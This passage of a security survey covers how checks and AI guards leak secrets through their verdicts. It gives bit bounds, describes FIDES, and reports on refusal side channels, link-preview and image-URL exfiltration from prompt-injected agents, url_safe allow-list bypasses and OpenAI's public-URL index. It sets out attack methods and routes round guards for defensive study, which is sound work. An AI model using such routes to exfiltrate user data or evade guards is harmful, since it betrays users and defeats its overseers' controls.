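A check reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits per query on average, and it reaches this maximum when all *k* groups are equally likely. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) gives this result for programs in general. A program satisfies noninterference exactly when there is only one group, because log<sub>2</sub> 1 is zero.

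After *n* queries, the attacker has seen one of at most *k<sup>n</sup>* sequences of outcomes, even if they chose each query based on earlier replies. So *n* queries can reveal at most log<sub>2</sub>(*k<sup>n</sup>*), or *n* log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. This limit also holds if the check is partly random.

| What the attacker sees | Distinguishable outcomes | Most it can reveal per query |
|---|---|---|
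| "Allowed" or "blocked" | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 1 with two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| "Safe", or "unsafe" with any combination of 14 hazard codes | 16,384 | 14 bits |
| 100 characters of free text, with 95 choices for each | 95<sup>100</sup> | 657 bits |

These are averages, so a lucky guess can still reveal an entire password in one reply. But a verdict with *k* outcomes multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt by at most *k*, because the attacker can make only one guess for each outcome.

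Heusser and Malacaria built a tool that applies this counting to real software. It checks whether a function has more than two outcomes by searching for three secrets that give three different results with the same attacker input. They used it to prove that official patches for three flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had removed the leaks.

### A four-digit PIN

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If all are equally likely, the PIN holds log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. A check with two outcomes reveals at most one bit per query, so an attacker may need at least 14 queries to be certain of the PIN.

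Suppose the check reports only whether a guess equals a four-digit PIN. The attacker has to try one value after another, which takes about 5,000 guesses on average. If the check instead reports whether the PIN is higher than the guess, the attacker can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so 14 queries are always enough. The verdict is a single bit in both cases, but the attacker typically learns much more from each query to the second check.

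The first equality guess almost always fails, and a failure rules out only one of 10,000 possible values. On average, the guess reveals about 0.0015 bits. For a random 64-bit password, Heusser and Malacaria calculate about 3.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> bits, although the limit for any two-outcome check is one bit. An equality test can in principle reveal everything about a secret, as Sabelfeld and Sands note, but much more slowly than a program that prints the secret.

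A check that confirms the PIN one digit at a time falls between these two cases, because an attacker needs at most 40 guesses. Padding oracles work this way, with bytes instead of digits. The designer of a check therefore needs to know which questions an attacker can ask, as well as how long the answers are.

The halving method also depends on seeing each reply before choosing the next question. An attacker who had to choose all the "higher than" questions in advance would need 9,999 to be certain, one for each gap between neighbouring values. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) gives a general limit on this advantage. Fixed questions can achieve as much as adaptive ones if the attacker asks at most *n* times as many, where *n* is the number of different questions available.

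### Ordering outputs by capacity

Microsoft researchers have built the idea of limited answers into an AI agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels the data an agent handles. The labels record whether the data is confidential and whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the agent derives from labelled data inherits the label. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, which may, for example, forbid an agent that has read an untrusted email from sending money.

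Labels of this kind tend to spread until the agent can do very little. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of groups of agents on more than 9,000 tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls. Changing how the agents were connected, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, reduced the share of calls that sensitive labels affected. No arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

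FIDES declassifies by restricting the form of an answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to look through recent emails and create a calendar event if someone has requested a meeting. The main model never reads the emails. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and returns true or false. An attacker's email might change the answer from false to true, but it can't pass a sentence of instructions to the main model. If the answer is true, the second model extracts the details, and FIDES passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the main model.

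The type of each answer becomes part of its label. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry, from Booleans (true or false) to enumerations (a choice from a fixed list) to free text. A policy can let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action but block untrusted free text from doing so. Costa and colleagues justify this by noting that the Boolean limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit. The order also helps protect confidentiality, since each answer of a low type can leak only a little of a secret.

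The limit doesn't depend on how the second model behaves, because software can reject any output outside a short list even though nobody can reliably predict what a manipulated language model will generate. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the log<sub>2</sub> bound to agents on this basis, since processing an output afterwards can never add information about the secret. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, also defend agents against prompt injection by restricting data types.

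However, the FIDES labels record the type of an answer but not the number of answers. Under the published rule, combining two Booleans gives the label "Boolean", although together they can carry two bits. Fourteen Booleans could carry a four-digit PIN, and an enumeration with 10,000 entries could carry the same PIN in a single answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. Even without an attack, the policies reduced FIDES's task completion by between 4.5 and 16.2 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The tested version didn't use the technique that forces a model's output into a given type, because few tasks needed it. The results therefore support the labels and policies but provide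 little evidence about the type order.

### Measuring the leak from language models

The log<sub>2</sub> *k* bound is less helpful when the attacker sees free text, because *k* is enormous and most of the text may have nothing to do with the secret. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, therefore estimate how much attackers actually learn. Their main formula is

*N* = log(1/*ε*) / *I*,

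where *N* is the minimum number of queries the attacker needs and *ε* is the probability of failure the attacker will accept. *I* is the mutual information, in bits, between what the attacker sees in one reply and the property they want to learn. With the logarithm in base 2, an attacker who accepts a 1 percent chance of failure and learns 0.01 bits per query needs about 664 queries. At 0.1 bits per query, the number falls to about 66.

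The experiments covered seven language models and three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, getting harmful answers, and recovering text that the researchers had made a model forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. When they also saw the logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, they needed about a hundred. Showing them the model's reasoning reduced the number to a few dozen.

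For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries, as the formula predicts. Attacks that only reworded a fixed prompt needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern. These attacks targeted models, not checks, but they suggest that a monitor's developer should be careful about showing users scores or explanations along with the verdict.

The formula suits noisy replies, each of which shifts the odds a little. It fails for a reliable yes-or-no verdict on a yes-or-no secret. With a 1 percent failure rate, it gives a minimum of nearly seven queries, when one is obviously enough. For a secret with *K* possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin also give the bound

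*N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log<sub>2</sub> *K* − 1) / *I*.

By this bound, finding a PIN takes at least 13 queries if each query reveals one bit and the failure rate is the same. This is close to the 14 queries that the halving method needs.

### Outcomes that designers forget to count

Such a bound holds only if it counts every outcome the attacker can distinguish. A designer may count "allowed" and "blocked" and get one bit. If the attacker can also distinguish eight response times for each verdict, there are 16 outcomes and the limit is four bits. Random variation in the timing reduces the leak but rarely removes it. Lampson noted that suitable coding can send information reliably through a noisy channel however small the effect, although perhaps very slowly. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES doesn't cover timing, the size of network packets, or what an observer could infer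 from the order of the agent's tool calls.

Error text has the same effect. An error message that quotes one byte of the secret, as some OpenPGP software did, has 256 possible versions and can reveal eight bits. Free-text replies can leak data through features that are even easier to overlook. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that the length, format and style of harmless answers can depend on a secret the model is protecting. They recovered four-digit secrets from one model 82 percent of the time.

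The number of queries, *n*, must include queries from every session in which the secret stays the same. A cap of five queries per session allows 500 over a hundred sessions, and attackers can pool what they learn from several accounts. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ledger of how much each answer may reveal about private documents. Without a limit, the system revealed a planted six-digit code in response to 46 of 48 questions designed to extract it. With a limit of about 6 or 23 bits, one version never revealed it. The code holds only about 20 bits, so the 23-bit limit could not guarantee its secrecy, despite the test results. The 6-bit limit would also stop protecting the code if it reset after each answer, because four answers could together reveal more than 20 bits.

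A bound in bits also does not account for what the bits mean. If the secret is whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, a one-bit verdict can reveal all of it.

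## When "allowed" or "blocked" answers a question about a secret

Antivirus software, which scans files and blocks access to any that look malicious, had this problem before AI guards became common. Ichikawa (2019), in *Let's Make Windows Defender Angry*, showed that an outsider could use these blocks to read data on a server protected by Windows Defender, Windows's built-in antivirus program.

In Ichikawa's demonstration, a web application saved a secret in the same file as text supplied by a visitor. The visitor couldn't read the secret but could choose the text on either side of it. Ichikawa wrote text that Defender would class as malicious or harmless depending on the secret in between. If Defender blocked the file, the application returned an error; otherwise, it returned a normal page. Each attempt therefore answered one yes-or-no question about the secret.

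As well as comparing files with a list of known malware, Defender runs any scripts they contain in a simulated environment, where a script can read other parts of the same file. The attack relied on this. Of the other antivirus products Ichikawa tested, three also simulated scripts, but only Defender let the scripts read the surrounding text. Ichikawa expected smarter engines to create more oracles.

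The first version of the attack tested one value at a time and needed up to 256 attempts per byte. A later version used the halving method, testing whether the byte was above or below a chosen value, and needed about eight. Defender also overwrote the part of a file that it classed as malicious, which an attacker could exploit to erase entries from a log.

According to The Daily Swig's *Windows Defender spills secrets*, Microsoft said that Defender had no vulnerability and blamed the application for storing sensitive data and user-controlled data in one file. Eduardo Vela, a security researcher at Google, objected that this is common practice and that Defender had made it dangerous. Ichikawa saw no general way to patch the problem, because Defender was working normally, but thought that antivirus companies should deal with it. Ichikawa listed session files, server logs, databases and browser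 caches among the places where secrets and user text are stored together. The context window of a language-model agent also holds both.

### The filter that Chrome gave up

Ichikawa adapted the idea from attacks on the XSS Auditor, a filter in Google's Chrome browser. In a typical cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, someone hides a script in a link to a trustworthy website. The site copies the script into the page it sends back, and the visitor's browser runs it as part of the site. Starting in 2010, the Auditor compared each request with the scripts in the returned page. If it found a match, it disabled the script or blocked the page.

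The Auditor couldn't tell whether the site had copied a script from the request or the script was always on the page. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the filter's design document, describes how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious website loads another site's page inside its own and puts a guess about the page's contents in the request. If the Auditor blocks the page, the guess was right. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's pages, but the Auditor reacted to the page's contents.

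Chrome's developers tried to hide the verdict, as the designers of encryption software had done. They fixed most of the known ways for a website to detect a block, but some remained. In July 2019, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) proposed removing the Auditor. The reasons included information leaks between websites, the difficulty of fixing them all, the many ways attackers could get around the filter, and the legitimate sites it broke. Mike West, who approved the proposal, cited "the side-channels it creates". The developers disabled the Auditor that August and removed it in Chrome 78. The official notice, *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78* (Medley), mentions both the leaks and the ways around the filter. Google might have tolerated the leaks if the Auditor had stopped more attacks.

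### Filters around machine-learning models

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of such leaks in machine learning. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what a model alone reveals about its training data. Debenedetti and colleagues examined four kinds of component that developers put around a model, and found that each could reveal private data that the model alone would not reveal, or would reveal much less easily.

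| Component | What an attacker could learn | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes duplicates from training data | Whether a particular image was in the data | Detected 98 percent of the images present, with one false alarm per 10,000 absent |
| Preprocessing that splits text into tokens and cuts off long inputs | The model's vocabulary, which can include rare words from its training data | Recovered the full vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in about 820 million queries |
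| Filter that blocks output copied from training data | Whether a passage was in the data | Recovered about 90 percent of 1,000 private keys |
| Filter that rejects queries resembling earlier ones | What other users had submitted | Classified all 2,000 test images correctly |

The output filter is the most similar to today's AI guards. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot offered a filter to block this. If the filter works perfectly, any passage the system produces can't have been in the data. A missing passage is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unlikely to write it anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues removed most of this doubt by making the passage the model's most likely output, so if it was missing, the filter had probably blocked it.

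They then tested whether the filter could expose private keys, the secret files that people use to log in to remote computers. They took three versions of GPT-Neo, an openly available language model, and built a filter from every 20-token sequence in the models' training data. They added 1,000 private keys to the filter but did not train the models on them, so the models could not have memorized them. An attacker who knew only the standard opening line of a key file could recover about nine in ten keys from the filter's behavior. This took an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries per key, depending on the model. Each key held at most 4,096 bits, so the attack used at least 80 times as many queries as the minimum needed when each query reveals one bit.

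Debenedetti and colleagues built this filter themselves, but they also tested Copilot's filter, whose design was not public. They worked out from its behavior that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021. The training data was already public, so the experiment put nobody's secrets at risk.

The models in these experiments are now outdated, but the key recovery didn't depend on a weakness specific to GPT-Neo. It would work with any model that can be led to repeat a string, if a filter with access to secrets blocks some strings and not others.

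ChatGPT soon revealed part of a hidden list in a similar way. In late 2024, Ars Technica reported that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to produce certain names. Users compared results online and found six such names. OpenAI's interface for developers produced the same names normally, which pointed to a separate filter in the app. According to Willison (2024), many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The filter kept ChatGPT from repeating false claims about them, but anyone could find out whether a name was on the list by trying it.

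An outsider can also reconstruct a guard's rules more generally. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes training an imitation of a guard on its visible decisions, and reports doing so for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

### Guards on models that hold secrets

Many AI agents have access to secrets in their instructions, tools or documents. Developers often rely on a guard between the agent and the user to keep these secrets safe by blocking every reply that contains one. Suto argues that the guard's decisions can still reveal a secret, even if the guard works correctly and has never received the secret. An attacker may be able to get the agent to write a reply that the guard will block only if the secret has a certain property. The block then confirms the property, although the attacker never sees the reply. Suto likens this to a padding oracle, with the guard's refusal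 in place of the padding error.

By this argument, a more accurate guard gives the attacker clearer answers. The reasoning is sound if the attacker can make the reply depend on the secret in a way that the guard reacts to. How often that is possible with current products would have to be measured. Only the abstract of Suto's poster is public, and it includes no model names, success rates or query counts.

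In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) measure a closely related leak. In their main experiment, they put a 16-character code in each model's instructions and tried to persuade the model to reveal it, succeeding with 296 of 363 models. In an appendix, they tested whether refusals alone could reveal something about the code. They sent three models harmless requests, with and without a short fragment of the code, and counted the refusals.

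| Model | No fragment | Correct fragment | Same fragment with one letter in the wrong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Each model had instructions not to confirm or deny guesses about the code. MiMo and DeepSeek refused only when the fragment was present, so their refusals in effect confirmed some guesses. MiMo sometimes cited the secret as its reason for refusing, which reveals more than a bare refusal. Gemini complied every time, so its behavior in this test revealed nothing.

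Zoppi Serpa and colleagues present this as an observed case, not a systematic study. They used one code and one fragment, and they report refusal rates, not the recovery of a whole code. The same model held the secret and refused the requests, with no separate guard. The results show that refusals can depend on a hidden secret, but they don't directly test Suto's claim about a guard that has never received the secret.

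### Noisy verdicts

A language-model guard may allow a request once and block the same request the next time. An attacker who can repeat the request can still use these verdicts by averaging out the noise, as the Lucky Thirteen attack did with random network delays.

DeepSeek refused half of the requests that contained the correct fragment and none of the others. If those were its true rates and attempts were independent, seven attempts would be enough to test a guess with 99 percent confidence, because a correct fragment would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing no refusals. But the samples are small. A model that refuses the other requests up to about 14 percent of the time could plausibly produce no refusals in 20 attempts, and the attacker would then need more repetitions to tell a right guess from a wrong one.

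A weaker signal takes more queries to read. Suppose a guard blocks a request 60 percent of the time if the answer to the attacker's question is yes, and 40 percent of the time if it is no. An attacker who goes by the majority of verdicts needs about 130 queries to be right 99 percent of the time. If the rates are 51 and 49 percent, the attacker needs about 13,500. In general, reducing the gap between the two rates to a tenth of its size multiplies the number of queries by a hundred.

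This can be an obstacle if the operator limits the number of queries or notices the repetition. Repeating a question also doesn't help if the guard makes the same mistake every time. The attacker then has to ask in a different way, which may fail for the same reason.

Errors also matter more when the attacker has many possibilities to test. Debenedetti and colleagues could tell whether a candidate for the next token of a private key was correct with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. But there were over 10,000 candidates at each step, so an error rate of one in a thousand would still leave about ten false ones. To recover the keys, they also favored common tokens and abandoned guesses that led nowhere. Copilot's filter seemed to use approximate matching, which gave misleading results for some older code, but the change in October 2021 was still clear.

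Deliberately adding randomness to a guard has the same limits. Removing the leak completely would take so much randomness that the verdicts no longer depended on the content, which would make the guard useless as a filter.

### Whether to give the checker the secret

A developer could give the guard a copy of the secrets so that it can recognize them in a reply. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which takes this approach to protect the private records held by a personal assistant. Ordinary software intercepts every message or document edit that the assistant tries to send out. If the recipient is unknown and the assistant may have drawn on protected records, a separate language model compares the records with the proposed text. It answers only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal something about the records.

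Access to the records lets this checker catch leaks that a simple text filter would miss. In one attack, an outsider asks the assistant to correct a shared list that mixes true and invented facts about someone. The assistant deletes the invented facts. It has written nothing private, but the outsider can infer from its deletions that the remaining facts are true. The attack exposed 75.6 percent of the sensitive items when the assistant's only defense was a detailed set of instructions, but 2.3 percent with FlowSeal.

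Shim and colleagues also measured leaks from a different attack, with and without a working checker. With the full system, 0.5 percent of the items leaked. When the checker approved everything, 24.9 percent leaked. When it blocked everything for unknown recipients, 1.3 percent leaked, but the assistant completed none of the harmless test tasks, compared with 72.4 percent with the working checker.

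The checker's verdict depends on the records by design. The outsider doesn't see a BLOCKED verdict but may notice its effects, because the assistant then rewrites the text and tries again. FlowSeal increased running time by 37 percent compared with no defense, and Shim and colleagues attribute the increase to these exchanges. A slow or unusually vague reply could therefore suggest that the first draft contained something true.

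FlowSeal partly guards against this by instructing the checker to block text that denies a protected fact as well as text that confirms one. If the checker does this reliably, a right guess and a wrong one lead to the same verdict. However, none of the eight attacks in the evaluation is designed to extract the records from the verdicts, and Shim and colleagues exclude side channels such as traffic analysis from their threat model. The low leak rates are good evidence that the checker keeps private facts out of the assistant's messages and edits, but they provide little evidence about what an outsider could infer from its blocks.

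A checker of this kind also needs its own access to the secrets, which gives attackers another place to look for them. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) describes a system that stores all its secrets unencrypted in a central file, and warns that the file would be highly desirable to attackers.

Withholding the secrets from the checker avoids an extra copy of them, but the checker then misses more disguised leaks. By Suto's argument, its verdicts may still reveal a secret indirectly. The developer's alternative is to give the checker the secrets, which helps it recognize leaks but makes its verdicts depend directly on the secrets.

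Designers of statistical databases faced a similar problem. Their programs answer questions about totals and averages but refuse any question whose answer would reveal an individual's data. Suppose a user knows that three employees received bonuses totalling $15,000 and asks for the largest bonus. If it is more than $5,000, the answer doesn't reveal any particular person's bonus, so the program gives it. If all three bonuses are exactly $5,000, the answer would reveal them all, so the program refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so the refusal also reveals all three bonuses.

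*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to keep refusals from leaking data. The program decides whether to refuse based only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. In the example, the known total allows for the bonuses being equal, and if they were, giving the largest one would reveal too much. The program therefore refuses whatever the real amounts are. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it.

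A guard on an AI agent could follow the same principle by judging each request before the agent uses anything confidential. For example, it could refuse every request to repeat part of a password, whether or not the user's guess is correct. This would cause more unnecessary refusals, just as the database program now withholds the largest bonus even when revealing it would be harmless. The guard would also miss a request whose purpose the user has disguised, and it couldn't block a reply containing the secret because it never examines replies.

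## Checks that contact a web address

A check that opens a web address can leak a whole password in one request, whereas a guard that leaks through its refusals usually reveals at most one bit per query.

### What leaves the machine

A web address starts with the name of a site, followed by the path to a particular page and often some extra values, such as a search term. To find the site's server, a computer first sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names. An internet provider or a large technology company usually runs the resolver. If the resolver doesn't already know the answer, it asks a name server that the site's owner has chosen and may run, so the owner can learn about the visit from the lookup alone. A site's name can be up to 253 characters long, which leaves room for a secret. WSO2's quick check, which only looks up the name, therefore reveals less than a full web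 request but still contacts outsiders. Lan and colleagues list name lookups among the channels they did not test in their study of leaking agents.

The computer then asks the server for the page. On an encrypted connection, someone watching the network can usually see the site's name but not the rest of the address. The server's operator receives the whole address, including the path and the extra values, except for any part after a hash sign. Browsers don't send that part, but scripts on the page can read it. The operator also sees the time of the request, the network address it came from and usually the name of the software that sent it. Even if the address contains no secret, the time shows when a person or program processed the message.

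A checker that opens an address sends out any secret the address contains before it can judge the page. Running the check in a sandbox protects the checker's computer from a malicious page but still sends the address. Requesting only a page's status, without its contents, also sends the same address. The checker could remove the extra values first, but it would then be testing a different address, and the secret could be in the path or domain name instead. It has to decide whether an address might contain a secret before it contacts anyone who could read it.

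Opening an address can also change something, as when the spam filters unsubscribed people from mailing lists. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) tested for this risk in *The Silent Spill*, a study of private links that had become public. They identified 24 types of password-reset and backup-code links, opened links of each type for their own accounts, and found that opening them neither cancelled the old codes nor created new ones. A link checker's developer can't run such a test for every address a model might produce.

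### Link previews

Many chat programs preview, or "unfurl", any link in a message by fetching the page and displaying its title, a description and perhaps a picture. The preview works as an informal check because it gives readers some idea of where the link leads. This was fairly harmless while people wrote the links, but an AI agent in the same chat may have been manipulated into putting private data in a link.

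*The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, an August 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, describes the risk in Slack, a workplace chat program. By default, Slack previews all links that users and apps post. If a chatbot posts a link containing part of an earlier conversation, Slack immediately contacts the linked site and sends it that text. A firewall around the chatbot doesn't stop the request because it comes from Slack. The chatbot's developer can prevent the leak with two settings that turn off previews for the chatbot's messages.

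The same default also exposed users of newer products. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant used through messaging apps, was vulnerable when connected to Telegram with the default settings. An attacker who gets an agent to write a malicious link normally has to wait for the user to click it, but with link previews on, the data leaves as soon as the agent replies. Users can turn previews off by changing one line in OpenClaw's settings file. PromptArmor suspects that many other agents have the same problem and set up a public website where people can test theirs. It also wants messaging companies to let developers control previews for each chat or channel.

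Opening an email can also leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. When the user opened such an email, the mail program could load images from outside websites and leak data through the image addresses, much as in the EFAIL attack.

Previews can deliver an attack as well as leak data. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the hidden instructions reached the model through a preview that the assistant fetched automatically, so a user might never have seen them.

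### Scanners that published private links

Some addresses need to be kept secret. Anyone who has a password-reset link can use it, and many services let anyone with a long, unguessable link open a document without logging in. Opening such a link reveals nothing new to the site's owner, but if a security tool sends the link to an outside scanning service, that service gains access to whatever the link opens.

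The service urlscan.io opens submitted web addresses and reports what it finds. Companies can connect it to their software, for example to scan every link in incoming email. According to PortSwigger's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services*, the security company Positive Security began investigating the service in 2022, after GitHub warned customers that a third party had accidentally leaked the addresses of some of their pages. Positive Security found that anyone could search urlscan.io's public results for password-reset links, invoices, meeting invitations and requests to sign documents.

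Misconfigured security tools had submitted these links as public scans. Many of the tools ignored the privacy setting in the customer's account. One employer discovered that its automated email procedure had published a link to an employee's work contract. The tools were supposed to protect the emails' recipients, but a published reset link could let an outsider take over an account.

Urlscan.io released an improved version in July 2022 and explained its visibility settings in *Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022). Anyone can see a public scan. Paying customers, whom the company says it vets, can also see unlisted scans. Only the submitter and their team can see private scans. Customers can set a maximum visibility for all their scans, and urlscan.io blocks or deletes scans of certain kinds of address. The company still encouraged people to use public or unlisted scans where possible, because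 shared results help others recognize attacks. Urlscan.io's chief executive, Johannes Gilger, told PortSwigger's news site that such a platform "will always carry the risk of unintended information disclosure".

The problem persisted in 2025. Between January and April, Ramadan and colleagues collected about 6.1 million addresses from urlscan.io, two other scanning services, the Wayback Machine's web archive and text-sharing sites. Their software flagged 12,331 as potentially exposing private material, and about 83 percent of these came from the three scanning services. The flagged addresses included 26 live password-reset links and 12 open sessions for signing documents. In a manual review of 232 flagged addresses, 28 exposed nothing sensitive. When the software revisited a random 2,000 flagged addresses 75 days later, 38 percent were still open to anyone.

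The flagged addresses make up 0.2 percent of the collection, but this isn't an estimate for scanned links in general, because Ramadan and colleagues searched for sites and words associated with payments, logins and documents. Also, urlscan.io supplied 90 percent of the addresses, partly because it was the easiest source to search. The study shows that private links still reach public scanners years after a widely reported warning, but not how many came from automatic checks and how many from people. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that scanners keep results private by default, hide values that look like keys, and delay publication so that people have time to cancel exposed links. They warn that hiding such values will miss secrets in unusual formats.

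### Instructing the model or blocking the request

An operator can try to prevent leaks through web requests by instructing the model to ignore commands in outside text, or by having ordinary software block the requests. Lan and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the main experiment, they hid instructions in one of four parts of a page, delivered the page directly or through redirects (automatic forwarding from one address to another), and had the agent send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 120 other runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, so the hidden instructions caused the leaks.

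They then tested defenses on one of the most reliable attacks, with 30 runs for each.

| Defense | Runs in which a request reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Instruction to treat web content as data, never as commands | 20 of 30 |
| Markers around outside text | 30 of 30 |
| Instruction and markers | 17 of 30 |
| List of permitted sites | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for suspicious sites and addresses | 0 of 30 |
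| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for random-looking values in the address | 0 of 30 |
| All of the above | 0 of 30 |

The instruction helped somewhat, but the attack still succeeded in most runs. Adding the markers made little difference, and chance could easily explain the gap between 20 and 17 runs. The list of permitted sites stopped the attack in all 30 runs because it doesn't depend on the model. The agent tried to contact the attacker each time, and the software refused.

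This result was almost certain in advance because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's site that no sensible list would include. They point out that real attackers can use redirects or break into a permitted site. The results for the last two filters are harder to interpret. The agent tried to send data in every run with no defense, in 23 percent of runs with the word filter, and in none with the filter for random-looking values. A filter that acts after the model has requested a web page shouldn't change how often the model makes such requests. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values because of the monitoring, but they don't describe telling the model about the filter.

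A filter that examines one request at a time can also miss a secret sent in pieces. At least one request reached the attacker in 99 percent of runs with a whole secret and 77 percent of runs with a divided one. The small model often failed to follow the more complicated instructions. A more capable model might follow them more reliably, but it might also be better at recognizing the attack. The study supports enforcing limits in software outside the model, but provides little evidence on how to choose the permitted addresses.

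### Why lists of trusted sites failed

OpenAI's first protection for ChatGPT shows how difficult that choice is. In April 2023, Rehberger told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak conversations by displaying an image from an attacker's server. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed that May with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material for a page. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes OpenAI's fix, url_safe, which appeared in December 2023.

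Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI server and loaded the image only if the server classified the address as safe. This lookup didn't reveal the conversation to anyone new, because OpenAI already had it. OpenAI didn't publish its criteria, and Rehberger could not work them out. In a quick test, url_safe approved nine of 36 similar addresses on his own website.

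Researchers later found that url_safe approved every address on some sites. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), by the security company Tenable, reports that these sites included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's result links forward visitors to the sites it lists, so an approved address could lead to an attacker's server. Tenable told OpenAI about this in December 2024 and had seen no fix by March 2025. On August 1, 2025, Rehberger published another bypass in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* explains that url_safe also approved every address on a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage space and log the requests it receives. According to Rehberger, OpenAI added protections against these attacks around the same time.

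Willison has collected several examples of similar gaps in other companies' lists. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers could buy it. Salesforce then corrected the list and restricted the links that its agent could produce. The default list for Google's programming tool Antigravity included a service for recording incoming requests. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could receive files through an ordinary customer account. The sites on these lists were identified by the company behind them, but data sent to a site can leak to anyone able to read it there.

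OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. The first is redirects, as in Tenable's case. The second is that people visit far more sites than any list can cover, so a strict list would produce many false alarms and users would learn to click past warnings. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some support for this concern. As Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding assistant that regularly asked them to approve its actions, and only 13.6 percent refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic used the study to promote an automatic alternative, and approving a command isn't the same as opening a link, but the low refusal rate casts doubt on any protection that depends on users reading warnings.

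### An index of public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check that tests whether an exact web address is already public, not whether the site has a good reputation. It works in four steps.

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web by following links, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software compares the address with the crawler's index.
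3. If the same address is in the index, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user, who can decide whether to open the link. The warning explains that the address is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

An address that an agent has just assembled from someone's email is very unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler has never processed the email. The check therefore doesn't have to recognize a secret or detect a prompt injection. This is useful because, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that human fraudsters use. However, the check also stops harmless addresses, such as those of pages too new for the crawler to have found.

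OpenAI guarantees only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself when it fetches something. "Quietly" means the guarantee doesn't cover leaks that happen when the user opens a link despite a warning. OpenAI also doesn't promise that a page's contents are true or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to deceive the user, or that browsing is safe in general. An index can contain a private link if someone has already published it, but the agent reveals little by opening it.

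A companion paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, gives the technical details. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger welcomes the paper and calls the index a significant improvement. He understands that ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed into the conversation. His main practical worry is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check, or may forget to add it to a new feature.

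### Looking up an address without visiting it

OpenAI's index is one of several methods for checking an address without contacting its site. These methods differ in what the result shows and who can see the lookup.

| Method | What the result shows | Who sees the lookup |
|---|---|---|
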